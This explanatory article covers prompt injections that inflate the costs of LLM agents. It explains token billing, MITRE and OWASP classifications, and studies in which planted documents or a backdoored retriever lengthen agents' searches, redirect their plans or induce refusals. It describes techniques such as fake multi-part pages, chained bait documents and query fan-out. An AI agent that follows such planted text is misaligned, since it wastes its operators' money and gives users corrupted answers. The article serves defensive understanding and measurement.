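# Prompt injection that runs up the cost of LLM agents through forced retrieval and repeated processing

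## How an agent spends money as it reads and acts

In a prompt injection attack on software built around a large language model, someone writes text that makes the model act against the wishes of the people it works for. Much of the research on these attacks concerns stolen data and harmful actions, but an injection can also waste money. An attacker leaves text on a web page, in a shared document or in a support ticket. An AI agent reads it and then fetches more documents, repeats steps, hands work to other agents or reasons at length about something irrelevant. The agent uses only tools it has permission to use, and no data leaves the company. The harm is a larger bill, a slower service or an exhausted quota.

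The attack depends on how agents work and how model providers charge. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. On each pass, the model chooses an action and receives the result, and it continues until it decides to stop. Each pass costs money, and much of the text the model reads comes from sources other than the user.

### One run, step by step

Suppose an employee asks a company's agent which of two suppliers offers the longer warranty. The question goes first to the host, the ordinary software around the model. The host sends the model the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may use, and the employee's question. All the text the model receives on one call is called the context.

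The model returns either an answer in plain language or a tool call, which is a structured request for the application to run a function, such as a search of the company's contracts. The model does not run the function itself. The application decides whether to carry out the request, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

Here the host runs the search, adds the first supplier's warranty terms to the conversation and calls the model again. Fetching text and placing it in the context is called retrieval. The context now holds everything from the first call, the model's search request and the warranty terms. If the terms cover only one supplier, the model will probably request another search, leading to a third call with an even longer context. The run ends when the model returns an answer instead of a tool call.

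The simplest version of this loop, which Costa and colleagues write as an eight-line algorithm, has no other exit. Hosts can add their own limits. Without them, the agent stops only when the model judges that it has enough information, and that judgement draws on whatever text the tools returned. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, says that the agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. That many calls could fill the context window, the most text that one model call can hold.

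Many of an agent's tools belong to third parties. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, so a host can call a remote document service much as it would call its own database. MCP specifies how requests and results travel but leaves the host to maintain the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Billable State* that this remained true after the July 2026 version of the protocol made each request stateless, meaning that it carries no memory of earlier ones. The remote service's operator therefore controls what text comes back, while the host controls how much of it enters the next model call and how long it stays in the conversation.

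### What the provider charges for

Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Output tokens cost more than input tokens. Two of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, each have a list price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*; OpenAI, *Flagship models*).

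Input means the whole context, including tool descriptions, the model's earlier tool calls and everything the tools returned. Some tools also carry a fee. Both companies charge $10 per thousand web searches on top of the tokens. Anthropic counts search results as input when they arrive and again in later turns of the conversation.

To estimate the cost of answering the warranty question, suppose that the agent needs only one document, that the instructions, tool descriptions and question total 3,000 tokens, and that the model uses 200 tokens for one tool call and 500 for its answer. The document sizes below are Anthropic's examples of typical content, and the prices are the $8 and $40 above, with no discounts or search fees.

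| Document the agent fetches | Tokens in the document | Cost of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Average web page | 2,500 | about 10 cents |
| Large documentation page | 25,000 | about 28 cents |
| Research paper as a PDF | 125,000 | about $1.08 |

The employee may get the same two-sentence answer in all three cases, and the screen doesn't show which document the agent had to read to produce it.

Output also includes reasoning tokens, the text that current models usually generate to work through a problem before they answer. Providers bill these tokens at the output rate without showing them. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response. If it reaches its output limit while still reasoning, the customer pays for the input and the reasoning and may receive no visible answer. According to Anthropic's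 *Thinking*, the company's newest models return an empty reasoning field by default, and the customer pays for the full reasoning whether or not it is shown. At $40 per million tokens, 10,000 reasoning tokens add 40 cents, four times the cost of the entire web-page run in the table. A developer can find the count in the usage data returned with the response, but the person who asked the question normally can't see it.

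Prompt caching lowers the bill, but much more for some kinds of token than for others. The host resends the conversation on every call, so most of the input in a long run is text the provider has already processed. InfoQ (2026) reports that the total data sent by OpenAI's coding agent grows quadratically over a conversation, which makes caching especially important there. With caching, the provider stores its processed form of the earlier text and charges less to reuse it. A million cached tokens cost $0.20 on Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price, and $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra, a twentieth of the normal price.

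Storing the text costs extra, though. Both companies' cheapest option is 1.25 times the input price, and the stored copy lasts five minutes at Anthropic and thirty at OpenAI. The discount can't apply the first time the model reads a newly fetched document, because the document isn't in the cache yet. The discount also doesn't apply to output. In Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session on an older model, with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens, caching 40,000 of the input tokens cuts the input charge from 25 cents to 7. The output charge stays at 37.5 cents, so the total, including a small fee for running time, falls only from about 71 cents to 53. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, points out that cached tokens also take up as much room in the context window as any others.

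### Who pays

Under metered access, a developer or company pays the model provider for every token its agent uses. A shop that runs a support agent this way pays for each customer's conversation, including whatever the agent reads during it.

In *OverThink*, a study of attacks that lengthen hidden reasoning, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) observe that consumer products such as ChatGPT and Copilot are free or have a fixed price, so the user pays the same however long the model reasons. The service bears the extra cost. If it buys its model from another company, it pays that company more. If it runs its own model, it loses computing capacity that other customers could have used.

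Flat-rate plans often cap usage, so an attack may still harm the user. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor whose blog tracks model prices, reports that ChatGPT's business plans include the top model with a weekly or monthly limit on messages. Under such a limit, a message that sets off a long run still counts as one message, so the user loses only time. An allowance that counts tokens would run down faster, and OpenAI now lists per-token rates for some use inside ChatGPT. Who an attack harms therefore depends on the contracts between the user, the application's owner and the model provider.

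### Why a document can steer the agent

The host labels each message in a conversation with a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the request, assistant for the model's output, and tool for whatever a tool returned. One might expect the model to obey system and user messages and treat tool messages only as information.

The role labels don't enforce anything. As Costa and colleagues describe, software turns the list of messages into a single string before each call, and the model generates its next output from that whole string, in which the labels are just more text. Training can teach a model to give little weight to commands inside tool results, but this only makes compliance less likely. No part of the model checks where a sentence came from before the sentence can affect the output. Costa and colleagues call defences that rely on such training, or on filters that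 look for suspicious text, probabilistic, meaning that they may catch a given attack but aren't guaranteed to.

Better training would not remove the problem entirely, because many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The to-do list is both data from a tool and a set of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. Milder cases are common. A manual may refer the reader to an appendix as honest guidance, but an attacker could add the same reference, word for word, to make the agent fetch another file.

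Researchers distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker alters the prompt itself, typically by typing into the application as its user. In indirect injection, the attacker places text in material that the agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. Someone who wastes a free chatbot operator's money by typing into the chatbot is using direct injection and has to keep sending prompts to do more damage. An attacker using indirect injection needs no account with the victim and writes the text only once. The injection then runs whenever a request from one of the victim's users leads the agent to that text.

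Costa and colleagues illustrate indirect prompt injection with a request to summarise recent emails about a project, where one of the emails contains a command to send private mail to an outsider. They later say that an attacker might also aim to raise operating costs by making the agent take more turns than the task needs or use expensive tools unnecessarily. They also note that models sometimes make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy. A wasteful run is therefore only weak evidence of an attack.

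### Earlier attacks on the bill

Attacks on a victim's budget are older than language models. An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests until it can't serve anyone. A cloud service can respond to a flood by adding machines, but its owner then has to pay for them. Christofer Hoff, a security architect at Unisys, named this economic denial of sustainability in a blog post that *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) dates to November 2008. *Cloud Attack* (Cohen, 2009) summarised the aim as making the cloud's cost model unsustainable for the company that relies on it. *Abusing Public Third-Party Services for EDoS Attacks* (Wang, Xi and colleagues) later showed that such attacks could be very cheap to carry out.

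The term "denial of wallet" comes from serverless computing, where a developer uploads a function and pays only for the time it runs. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as deliberate, continual and large-scale triggering of such functions until the bills exhaust the victim's finances. An attacker can raise the bill by triggering more functions, making each one run longer, or making it use more resources. They also proposed a slower "leech" attack, which calls the service at a rate low enough to pass for normal traffic, and imagined a company using it to make a startup pay for fake growth. When they wrote, nobody had publicly recorded a denial-of-wallet attack. One of their observations applies directly to agents: a limit on running time or request rate caps the bill, but an attacker who can reach the limit may then be able to shut out legitimate users.

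In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that a neural network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same length. For language models, much of the difference comes from the number of tokens. A misspelled word may break into many more tokens than a familiar word of the same length; in one of their examples, a single typing error raises the count from four to seven. A model may also produce a longer output for one input than for another. Shumailov and colleagues searched for inputs that would maximize energy use and delay, and often raised both thirtyfold on language models. With a 50-character input, they increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from one millisecond to six seconds.

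In those experiments the attacker submitted the input directly, and the extra cost fell mainly on whoever ran the hardware. Shumailov and colleagues note that machine-learning services could set a price per query because they had modelled the average cost. Token billing passes much more of the variation in cost on to the customer. Agents add the repeated triggering that Kelly and colleagues worried about, but the attacker no longer has to send the requests because the victim's own software makes the next call. Zhang and colleagues accordingly use "denial of wallet" for agents too, where an attacker-controlled tool result stays in the conversation and the victim pays to process it again on later calls.

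## What counts as a cost-inflating injection

"Denial of wallet" now covers both a flood of requests to a serverless function and a tool result that an agent pays to process over and over. A rate limit may stop the flood but does little about the tool result, so a narrower term helps. A cost-inflating injection is a prompt injection meant to make an agent do more billed work than its task needs. An attack is of this kind if it meets four conditions:

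- Text that someone wrote or placed in order to cause extra work reaches the agent.
- The agent responds with steps it has permission to take.
- Those steps add up to more billed work than the task needs.
- Someone other than the attacker pays for the extra work.

Suppose an employee asks an agent which of two suppliers offers the longer warranty, and someone has edited a page about one supplier to direct readers to years of superseded terms. The agent fetches them all with the search tool it would have used anyway, then gives the right answer. The company pays for forty documents when two would have been enough.

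Access control doesn't help much here because it checks each request against a list of what the agent may do, and reading an old contract is on the list. The list usually doesn't limit how often the agent may take a permitted step. Planted text that gets the agent to use a forbidden tool or delete a file causes a different and probably worse problem than a higher bill.

Billed work means anything that appears on an invoice or counts against a quota. An attacker can increase it by making one step bigger, even if the number of steps stays the same. Under the last condition, a researcher who sends their own metered agent into a loop has not attacked anyone, because they pay for the extra work themselves. A customer on a flat monthly fee who does the same to a vendor's agent has carried out an attack, because the vendor pays.

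### How MITRE and OWASP classify it

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The entry closest to cost-inflating injection is *Agentic Resource Consumption* (AML.T0034.002), in which an attacker uses prompt injection or poisoned tool data to push an agent into expensive tool calls that waste resources and use up its budget. The agent might make needless queries, split one query into many, or keep delegating tasks to itself. One of MITRE's examples is an instruction to search the internet for something the agent could have read from local data.

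MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives the entry's creation date as 30 March 2026 and places it under a broader technique called Cost Harvesting, alongside two other entries. A separate entry covers attacks meant to slow or shut down a service.

| MITRE entry | What the attacker does | Who makes the costly requests |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive Queries | Sends a very large number of ordinary requests | The attacker |
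| Resource-Intensive Queries | Sends fewer requests, each designed to be expensive | The attacker |
| Agentic Resource Consumption | Gets text into an agent's context that causes needless work | The victim's agent |
| Denial of AI Service | Overloads the system with requests or heavy inputs | The attacker |

MITRE's category and the four conditions overlap but do not match exactly. MITRE includes an agent that writes code containing an infinite loop, which would meet the four conditions if the victim ran the code and paid for the computing time. But MITRE's definition centres on tool calls, and planted text can make a model reason for longer without calling a tool, as in the OverThink attacks studied by Kumar and colleagues. MITRE lists prompts that require complex reasoning under Resource-Intensive Queries, where the attacker crafts the input. An injected document that prolongs reasoning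 therefore fits neither entry well.

The parent category, *Cost Harvesting*, fits less well because MITRE describes it as driving a victim's AI services "beyond normal operating capacity" to raise their cost. An injection that adds 40 cents to each of ten thousand runs costs the victim $4,000 but may never strain anyone's capacity.

MITRE also gives each technique a maturity label. It labels Agentic Resource Consumption "feasible", indirect prompt injection in general "demonstrated", and the theft of unsecured credentials "realized". Going by the plain meaning of those words, MITRE considers the cost attack possible but does not point to criminals who have carried it out.

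OWASP, a community organisation best known for its ranked list of web security flaws, uses a much wider category called unbounded consumption. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applied the term to applications that let users "conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of a model on some input. The examples included floods of requests and denial of wallet, but also copying a model by querying it many times. In all six attack scenarios, the attacker dealt with the model directly, and none involved an agent that picks up planted text while working for someone else.

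Unbounded consumption is a weakness in an application, whereas a cost-inflating injection is an attack that can exploit it. A support agent with no spending limit has the weakness even if nobody exploits it. OWASP lists prompt injection separately, so a cost-inflating injection belongs under both entries, with prompt injection covering how the attacker manipulates the agent and unbounded consumption covering why the bill can grow so large.

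In the list's new edition, released in August 2026, unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, which checked the ranks against OWASP's own source files. The entry's new wording also fits the agent attack more closely. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the changes, quotes the entry as describing attackers who trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". They may use crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows. Planted text that sends an agent on needless searches is a good example of a manipulated workflow. The category is still wider than injection because it also covers attacks that use stolen credentials.

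Sixth place is little indication of how often these injections happen. OWASP (2026) announced that it had tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents, but Invicti explains that a community vote made up three quarters of the score. The rest came from 6,639 incidents with enough detail to classify. Prompt injection kept first place even though the incident data alone would have dropped it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that organisations which block injections don't generate incident reports. That may be right, but it also means that readers can't infer an attack's frequency from its rank.

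### Floods, stolen keys and refusals

In a flood, the attacker sends many requests and the system does a normal amount of work on each. The damage grows with the attacker's effort, and the operator can see the traffic arriving. With an indirect injection, the victim's own users send a normal number of requests, and the extra work appears only after the agent has started. HackerDNA notes that limiting the rate of requests can't solve this alone, because requests differ so much in cost. An attacker could also combine the two methods by filing a thousand support tickets and planting text in every one.

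LLMjacking is the common name for stealing access to someone's model account and then using or selling that access. The thief typically obtains an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill, and sends prompts with it. The victim gets the bill, as in an injection, but the thief uses the account without permission and doesn't need any text to influence the victim's agent.

MITRE separates cost harvesting from resource hijacking by purpose. A hijacker wants the computing power, while a cost harvester wants the victim to lose money. Purpose doesn't settle every case, since a thief with a stolen key could also waste the victim's money out of spite. The attacker's route matters more for defence, because cancelling a stolen key ends the theft, but a company whose agent reads a planted page would have to cancel its own key, which stops the agent.

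Poisoned documents can also make a retrieval system refuse to answer. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted passages containing requests that safety-trained models decline. When the system retrieved such a passage along with a user's harmless question, the model often refused to answer because of the passage. Suo and colleagues first removed the questions that the systems refused without any attack, so that they could attribute the remaining refusals to the planted text. With one passage per question and no knowledge of the search component, they made GPT-4 refuse 79% of the questions in one collection and about 25% in each of two others. The models they tested are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

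A refusal attack reaches the agent the same way as a cost-inflating injection, but it usually makes the run cheaper because a refusal is short and ends the run. The user loses the service, and the company saves a few cents. If the user rephrases the question five times, the company may pay more than it would have for one good answer, and an attacker could plan for this. Without such retries, a refusal attack does not meet the condition on excess work.

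### Hard cases

A sincere request is not an injection, even if it is expensive to answer. For example, a customer might ask a shop's support agent to check three years of invoices for a duplicated charge. The agent may read hundreds of records, and the bill may exceed that of many attacks. But the customer wants the answer, and the agent can't give it without reading the records. The shop may decide not to offer this service, or to charge for it.

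A customer who persuades the same agent to write software is harder to classify. The shop pays for work unrelated to support, and the agent might use only permitted tools. But the customer wants the software and would be just as happy if it cost the shop nothing. In MITRE's terms, this is closer to hijacking. The case also shows that the word "task" is ambiguous. The task is whatever the user asked for when an outsider plants text in a document, but when the user is the attacker, it has to mean what the operator set up the agent to do, which operators don't always spell out.

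**An agent that loops with no attacker.** Suppose a search tool returns an error and the agent keeps retrying all weekend. This isn't an injection, because nobody wrote text to cause it. Accidents can still cost as much as attacks, and one loop led to a bill of about $50,000. It's impossible to tell an accident from an attack by the invoice, and even a full log may not be enough, because an attacker could deliberately publish a page that triggers an existing bug. That page would meet the first condition even if it just looked broken.

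Spending limits work equally well against accidents and attacks. In either case, someone has to fix the tool or the agent afterward. After an attack, they also have to find and remove the injected text, or the next user's request will set it off again.

Some publishers want to deter AI agents that read their pages without bringing them visitors or money. A notice asking agents to leave adds almost no work, but an endless series of generated pages, built to keep an agent reading, deliberately adds work. If the operator allows the agent to browse the web, these pages meet all four conditions.

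The agent's operator faces the same technical problem even if the publisher is defending property and the agent is the intruder. The publisher's defense may affect who is to blame, and perhaps what a court would decide. The maze is also poorly targeted. The publisher may resent a large AI company, but the person who pays is someone who asked their own metered agent a single question.

A tool result can be padded but truthful. For example, an agent asks a weather service for today's temperature in Leeds, and the service returns it along with 25,000 tokens of accurate station history. At $8 per million input tokens, reading that history once costs 20 cents. The result contains no instructions or false statements, and the agent makes the same calls it would have made without the padding.

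If the service's operator added the history to run up customers' bills, the result meets the four conditions, though it stretches the word "injection". Prompt injection normally changes what a model does, and here the model does the same thing with a larger input. Including the case is still reasonable, because the victim is charged in the same way and a limit on the size of tool results would help. But many honest services also return far more than the caller requested. The text looks the same whether its author was malicious or careless, so only evidence about the author can show whether it was an attack.

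Truthful text can also change what an agent does. Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) found in *OverServe* that a truthful status tool and an ordinary request to confirm completion could together raise API requests by up to 93.88 times, while the original task still passed its checks. A definition that required a lie or an explicit command would exclude such cases, and a filter based on it would miss them.

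### Defining excess without knowing the minimum

The condition on excess seems to assume that every task has a minimum amount of necessary work, but people use agents partly because they don't know what that minimum is. If the employee had known which two documents contained the warranty terms, they could have opened them without help. In hindsight, the agent needed to read only those two, but it may still have searched sensibly if it opened three wrong files first.

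Judging each step by how reasonable it looked at the time doesn't work either, because the attack succeeds by making a useless step look like good practice. If a page falsely states that newer terms have replaced it, a careful human employee would look for the newer terms. The agent's search for them is also justified, given what it has read.

Comparing two runs avoids both problems. A researcher can run the same agent on the same task with and without the adversarial text and count the difference in cost as excess. Dividing the cost of the attacked run by the cost of the clean run gives an amplification factor. This method doesn't require knowing the minimum, and it blames the attacker only for the waste the injection caused. Suppose an agent habitually makes ten tool calls when two would do, and an injection raises the number to twenty. The attacked run makes ten times as many calls as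 necessary, but the injection only doubled the number, and the agent's developer is responsible for the rest.

Agents don't behave identically each time, so the researcher needs several clean runs and several attacked ones. The researcher also has to decide what to remove for the clean runs. If the planted text sits in the only document that contains the answer, deleting the whole document may send the agent on a long, fruitless search, and the clean run could cost more than the attacked one. It's usually fairer to delete only what the attacker added. With the padded weather report, this means deciding which true facts count as padding, and a meteorologist and a tourist might disagree about that.

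The factor also depends heavily on the cost of the clean run. Suppose an injection turns an agent's usual run into the $1.08 research-paper run from the earlier price example. If the usual run is the 10-cent one with a web page, the cost rises about elevenfold and the company loses 98 cents. If it is the 28-cent one with a documentation page, the cost rises only about fourfold, but the company still loses 80 cents. A large factor may reflect little more than a cheap clean run, so it helps to know the added cost in tokens or dollars too.

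Outside a laboratory, the operator rarely has a clean run for comparison. It can replay the task without the suspicious text, but that costs money, and the operator first has to suspect something. More often, it compares the run with earlier ones of the same kind. If warranty questions usually take between two and six tool calls, a run with ninety is worth checking. Such a threshold will also flag a legitimate run for a customer with three years of invoices, and it will miss an injection that adds one call to every run. Researchers can measure the excess in an experiment, but in daily use the operator has to decide how much it is willing to spend before someone checks.

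### Whether the answer has to be correct

The four conditions don't require a correct answer. The employee may get the right warranty period, a wrong one because the irrelevant documents confused the model, or no answer because the run reached its limit. The company pays for the extra work in all three cases. Requiring correctness would exclude runs in which the model uses up its output allowance on reasoning and returns no visible text, even though these are among the most wasteful.

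Whether the agent answers correctly affects how long an attack lasts. A user who gets a good answer has no reason to complain, except perhaps about the wait, so the attack may go unnoticed until someone examines the bill. A wrong or missing answer gives people a reason to check the log. An attacker who wants to keep costs high for months should therefore prefer the agent to succeed, while one who wants to exhaust a quota quickly may not care.

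Whether an attacked run completes its task also affects how to interpret its measured cost. If the run fails, the user will probably try again, so the cost of that run alone understates the damage. Cost per completed task includes the retries, but it is undefined if every attempt fails. Two attacks with the same amplification factor can therefore do quite different amounts of harm, depending on how many runs complete the task.

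## Making an agent fetch more than the task needs

An injected document can increase the number of fetches only if reading one document can lead the agent to fetch another. One-shot retrieval doesn't allow this. The host sends the user's question to a retriever, which ranks stored documents by how well they match. The host then places a fixed number of the best matches in the context, and the model answers. If the developer sets that number at five, the system fetches five documents for every question. An attacker who gets a page into the top five can corrupt the answer, or add tokens by making the page long, but can't cause a sixth fetch.

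In agentic retrieval, the model writes each search query itself after reading the earlier results. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) divides such a run into rounds of one search each. If the retriever returns *K* documents per round and the agent stops after *T* rounds, the run fetches *K* × *T* documents, counting repeats. The developer usually fixes *K*. In one-shot retrieval *T* is always 1, but in agentic retrieval the agent decides whether to stop after reading the documents, so whoever writes the documents can influence *T*.

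*T* can be large even without an attack. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), compares ordinary retrieval systems, which search once per question, with deep research agents, which may search tens or hundreds of times to investigate an open-ended question and write a long report. Forty searches would look odd for a question about a warranty but normal for a market study. Luo and colleagues add that a research agent can reasonably study one direction more deeply, so an attack that makes it do so is harder to detect than one on an ordinary agent.

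### How a document can widen a search

Consider again the employee who wants to know which of two suppliers offers the longer warranty. Suppose a clean run takes two fetches, one per supplier. An attacker who controls some of the first supplier's pages could widen the search like this:

1. The agent fetches the first supplier's terms. The page carries a note that it is part one of six. Many document services do split long results into parts, so the agent fetches the other five.
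2. The last part refers the reader to newer terms, with a separate schedule for each of eight product lines. The employee didn't name a product line, so the agent splits its question into eight queries and fetches eight schedules.
3. Each schedule has an old date and a recommendation to confirm the period against the supplier's latest notice. The agent fetches eight notices.
4. The agent fetches the second supplier's terms and answers.

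The run now takes 23 fetches instead of two. If each of the 21 extra pages is an average web page of 2,500 tokens, reading them all once costs 42 cents at $8 per million input tokens. The bill will be higher if the host keeps the pages in context for later calls.

When a document claims that more results follow, the agent makes one extra fetch for each claimed part. Each pointer to another source also adds one fetch. Splitting a question into several queries can add far more, because each new query may return a document that causes another split. If every search leads to three more and the agent continues for three levels, it makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 searches. A fourth level brings the total to 120.

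An attacker can point the agent to a genuine public file instead of writing every extra document. Reading a 125,000-token research paper once costs a dollar. The agent still has to judge that the file might matter, which is more likely if the file is about the subject of the task.

Developers often tell agents to check claims against other sources, because a single page may be wrong. Injected requests for fresh or corroborating evidence exploit this habit. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier test of ten search agents in which defensive prompts increased checking but seldom got the agents to correct false claims they had already accepted. When an agent doesn't correct such a claim, the company pays for the extra checks and still gets a wrong answer.

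A planted page may not need to contain commands to make an agent fetch more. Luo and colleagues planted pages that contained no instructions and only introduced a made-up measure for comparing products. The attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports, while ordinary prompt injection had almost no effect with the same budget. They ran the tests in an offline sandbox and measured recommendations, not searches, but the same method could plausibly raise costs. An agent that accepts a new measure might look it up for every product, so one made-up measure could add ten searches to a comparison of ten products.

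### Evidence that planted documents redirect later searches

Few researchers have measured whether agents follow such leads at the victim's expense. Luo and colleagues classified 34 security studies of search and research agents and found only one that dealt with availability or cost. That study, a test of eight agent designs, ranked draining the victim's budget as the riskiest of its 14 classes of attack. There is better evidence that planted text can change what an agent searches for next, but it comes from attacks meant to corrupt answers.

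Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, planted a chain of documents. A bait document matches one of the agent's likely searches and gives it a reason to look up an invented subject. Since only the attacker has written about that subject, the next search returns the attacker's next document, which leads to another search, and so on. The last document contains the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can publish documents but can't see or change the agent's model, instructions or retriever.

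In one example from Choi and colleagues, the agent had to determine whether two plants, Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya, are both orchids. Its first search returned a bait document. Its next five searches were all about an invented author, and it never looked up the second plant. When the researchers tried two older attacks on the same question, the agent went back to the question and searched for the second plant.

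Across four models and three sets of questions, the agents gave the attacker's answer in 23% to 78% of cases. Against an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, the chain of documents succeeded on 39% of questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions each require facts from several documents. The rate fell to 12% when Choi and colleagues merged the same material into a single document.

They also varied the number of linking documents between the bait and the final answer. With no links, an agent built on the QwQ model gave the attacker's answer 19% of the time. With three links the rate rose to 51%, and with a fourth it fell to 31%. Longer chains often worked better than short ones, which matters for a cost attack because each link would be another search the user didn't need. However, the success rate doesn't measure how many searches the agent made, since the Qwen agent still gave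 the attacker's answer to 21% of the HotpotQA questions when there was no bait document to start the chain.

In another test, closer to a cost attack, Choi and colleagues removed the final document, so the chain led nowhere. Someone who only wants to waste searches could do the same. The Qwen agent never gave the attacker's answer, but its share of correct answers fell from 68% without an attack to 24%.

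In the main experiments, the attacker could watch the agent's searches through its public interface and write bait documents to match them. Some products hide their searches. When Choi and colleagues withheld the searches from the attacker, the attack's success rate against the QwQ agent on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 38%. They assumed that the search system had indexed the planted documents, which on the open web would have to compete with established pages.

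In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-researcher, an open-source deep research agent. It runs an initial search, uses the results to draft a list of sub-questions, and then searches for each one. At greater depths, it drafts further sub-questions from what it finds. In one example, a user asked about the state of commercial nuclear fusion, and the planted documents promoted sonofusion, a supposed alternative to the mainstream approach. The agent began researching sonofusion, and Pan and colleagues counted 77% of its sub-questions as contaminated.

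They then tested whether the damage came from the list of sub-questions or from the amount of planted material in each search. They saved the lists from runs with one planted document and from runs with five, then repeated the searches with each combination of list and number of planted documents. They scored the reports by the share of claims that matched the planted documents, giving more weight to claims they expected to influence readers more.

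| List of sub-questions taken from | Score with one planted document | Score with five planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Runs with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, adding four more planted documents made no difference, because the agent rarely asked questions that would lead to them. Changing the list raised the score even with only one planted document. This is good evidence that retrieved text can steer an agent's plan, and that the plan then determines what the agent retrieves.

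Pan and colleagues don't show that the agent retrieved more. The agent read a fixed number of documents per sub-question, so each planted document had to displace a genuine one, and they set the research depth themselves. Under those conditions, an attacker can change what the agent reads but has little control over how much. To raise the bill, the attacker needs an agent that can add sub-questions or levels on its own.

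Pan and colleagues also tried reminding the agent of the user's original question whenever it drafted new ones. On ten queries, this cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3%. The reminder would probably help less in the warranty example, where the agent stays on the subject because every extra document is about the supplier's warranty.

Both studies used models that were more than a year old by late 2026, including Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Newer models may be better at recognising an absurd detour, such as searching for an invented author when asked about orchids. A plausible detour, such as following a reference to a newer warranty schedule, is harder to recognise, and neither study tested one.

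### A retriever that prolongs searches

*Backdoor in the Loop*, published in September 2026, does measure search length and cost, but its attacker has much more access. Xu and colleagues suppose that the attacker has altered a retriever that a company downloads from a public repository. The company's documents, agent and instructions are unchanged. When a question contains a certain trigger, which may be an ordinary word, the retriever ranks documents differently. Otherwise it works almost normally.

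In the version meant to prolong searches, Xu and colleagues used records of earlier runs to estimate which passages tended to come just before the agent stopped. At the strongest setting, they trained the retriever to favour passages less likely to end the search. They tested it on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

| Questions | Trigger | Searches per question | Tokens in the final transcript | Answer score (F1) |
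|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No | 2.2 | 1,482 | 55 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 4.0 | 2,683 | 26 |
| TriviaQA | No | 1.5 | 1,034 | 81 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 2.9 | 1,931 | 57 |

The answer score measures, out of 100, how closely the wording of the agent's answer matches that of the correct one. The trigger raised the number of searches by 78% on HotpotQA and 88% on TriviaQA, and the token count by 81% and 87%. The average completion time rose by 80% and 126%, though Xu and colleagues processed many questions at once, so these aren't the delays a single user would see. At the weakest setting, the number of searches rose by only 16% and 25%.

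The token figures understate what a customer would be billed for, because they count each passage once, at the end of the run, rather than on every call that includes it. The transcripts are small, though. At $8 per million tokens, reading the 1,200 tokens added to an average HotpotQA transcript once costs about one cent.

Other versions of the attack prolonged searches without being designed to. In one, Xu and colleagues trained the retriever to return the same irrelevant article, about Pavia Cathedral, in nearly every round, and the agent made about one more search per question on average. In another, the retriever buried useful evidence. When asked about the "Georgia Peach", the agent normally needed two searches to name the baseball player Ty Cobb, but with the trigger it used all five allowed searches and found no answer. An agent that doesn't find what it needs will often search again,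 so an attacker who only wants to corrupt answers may also raise costs.

This attack isn't prompt injection, because nobody planted any text and the documents in the collection may all be legitimate. The company could end it by replacing the retriever. But like an injection, it relies on the agent continuing to search in response to what it reads.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize to prompt injection. An attacker who controls the ranking has more control than someone who plants one web page, because they can choose what the agent sees in every round. But the altered retriever could only choose among existing passages, none of them written to prolong a search, while an injected page can name the next thing to fetch. The increases in the table are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an injection could cause.

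### Injections on the live web

At least one website appears designed to waste the resources of AI agents. In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a study of prompt injections on public web pages. Its researchers searched for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. They then classified the matches with Google's Gemini model and checked the results by hand. One site had an injection written to lure AI readers to a separate page that streams endless text. Google suggests its author may have hoped to waste resources or cause timeouts.

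The cost of this page depends on the host. If the host cuts pages off at 25,000 tokens, the customer pays for up to that many tokens of junk, or up to 20 cents at $8 per million tokens. If the host waits for the page to finish loading, the model provider charges nothing for the wait, but the user's task stalls. Google doesn't report that the attack worked on any agent.

Google lists the page among attempts to deter AI agents, separately from the injections it labels malicious. It found the malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that figure probably doesn't include pages like this one.

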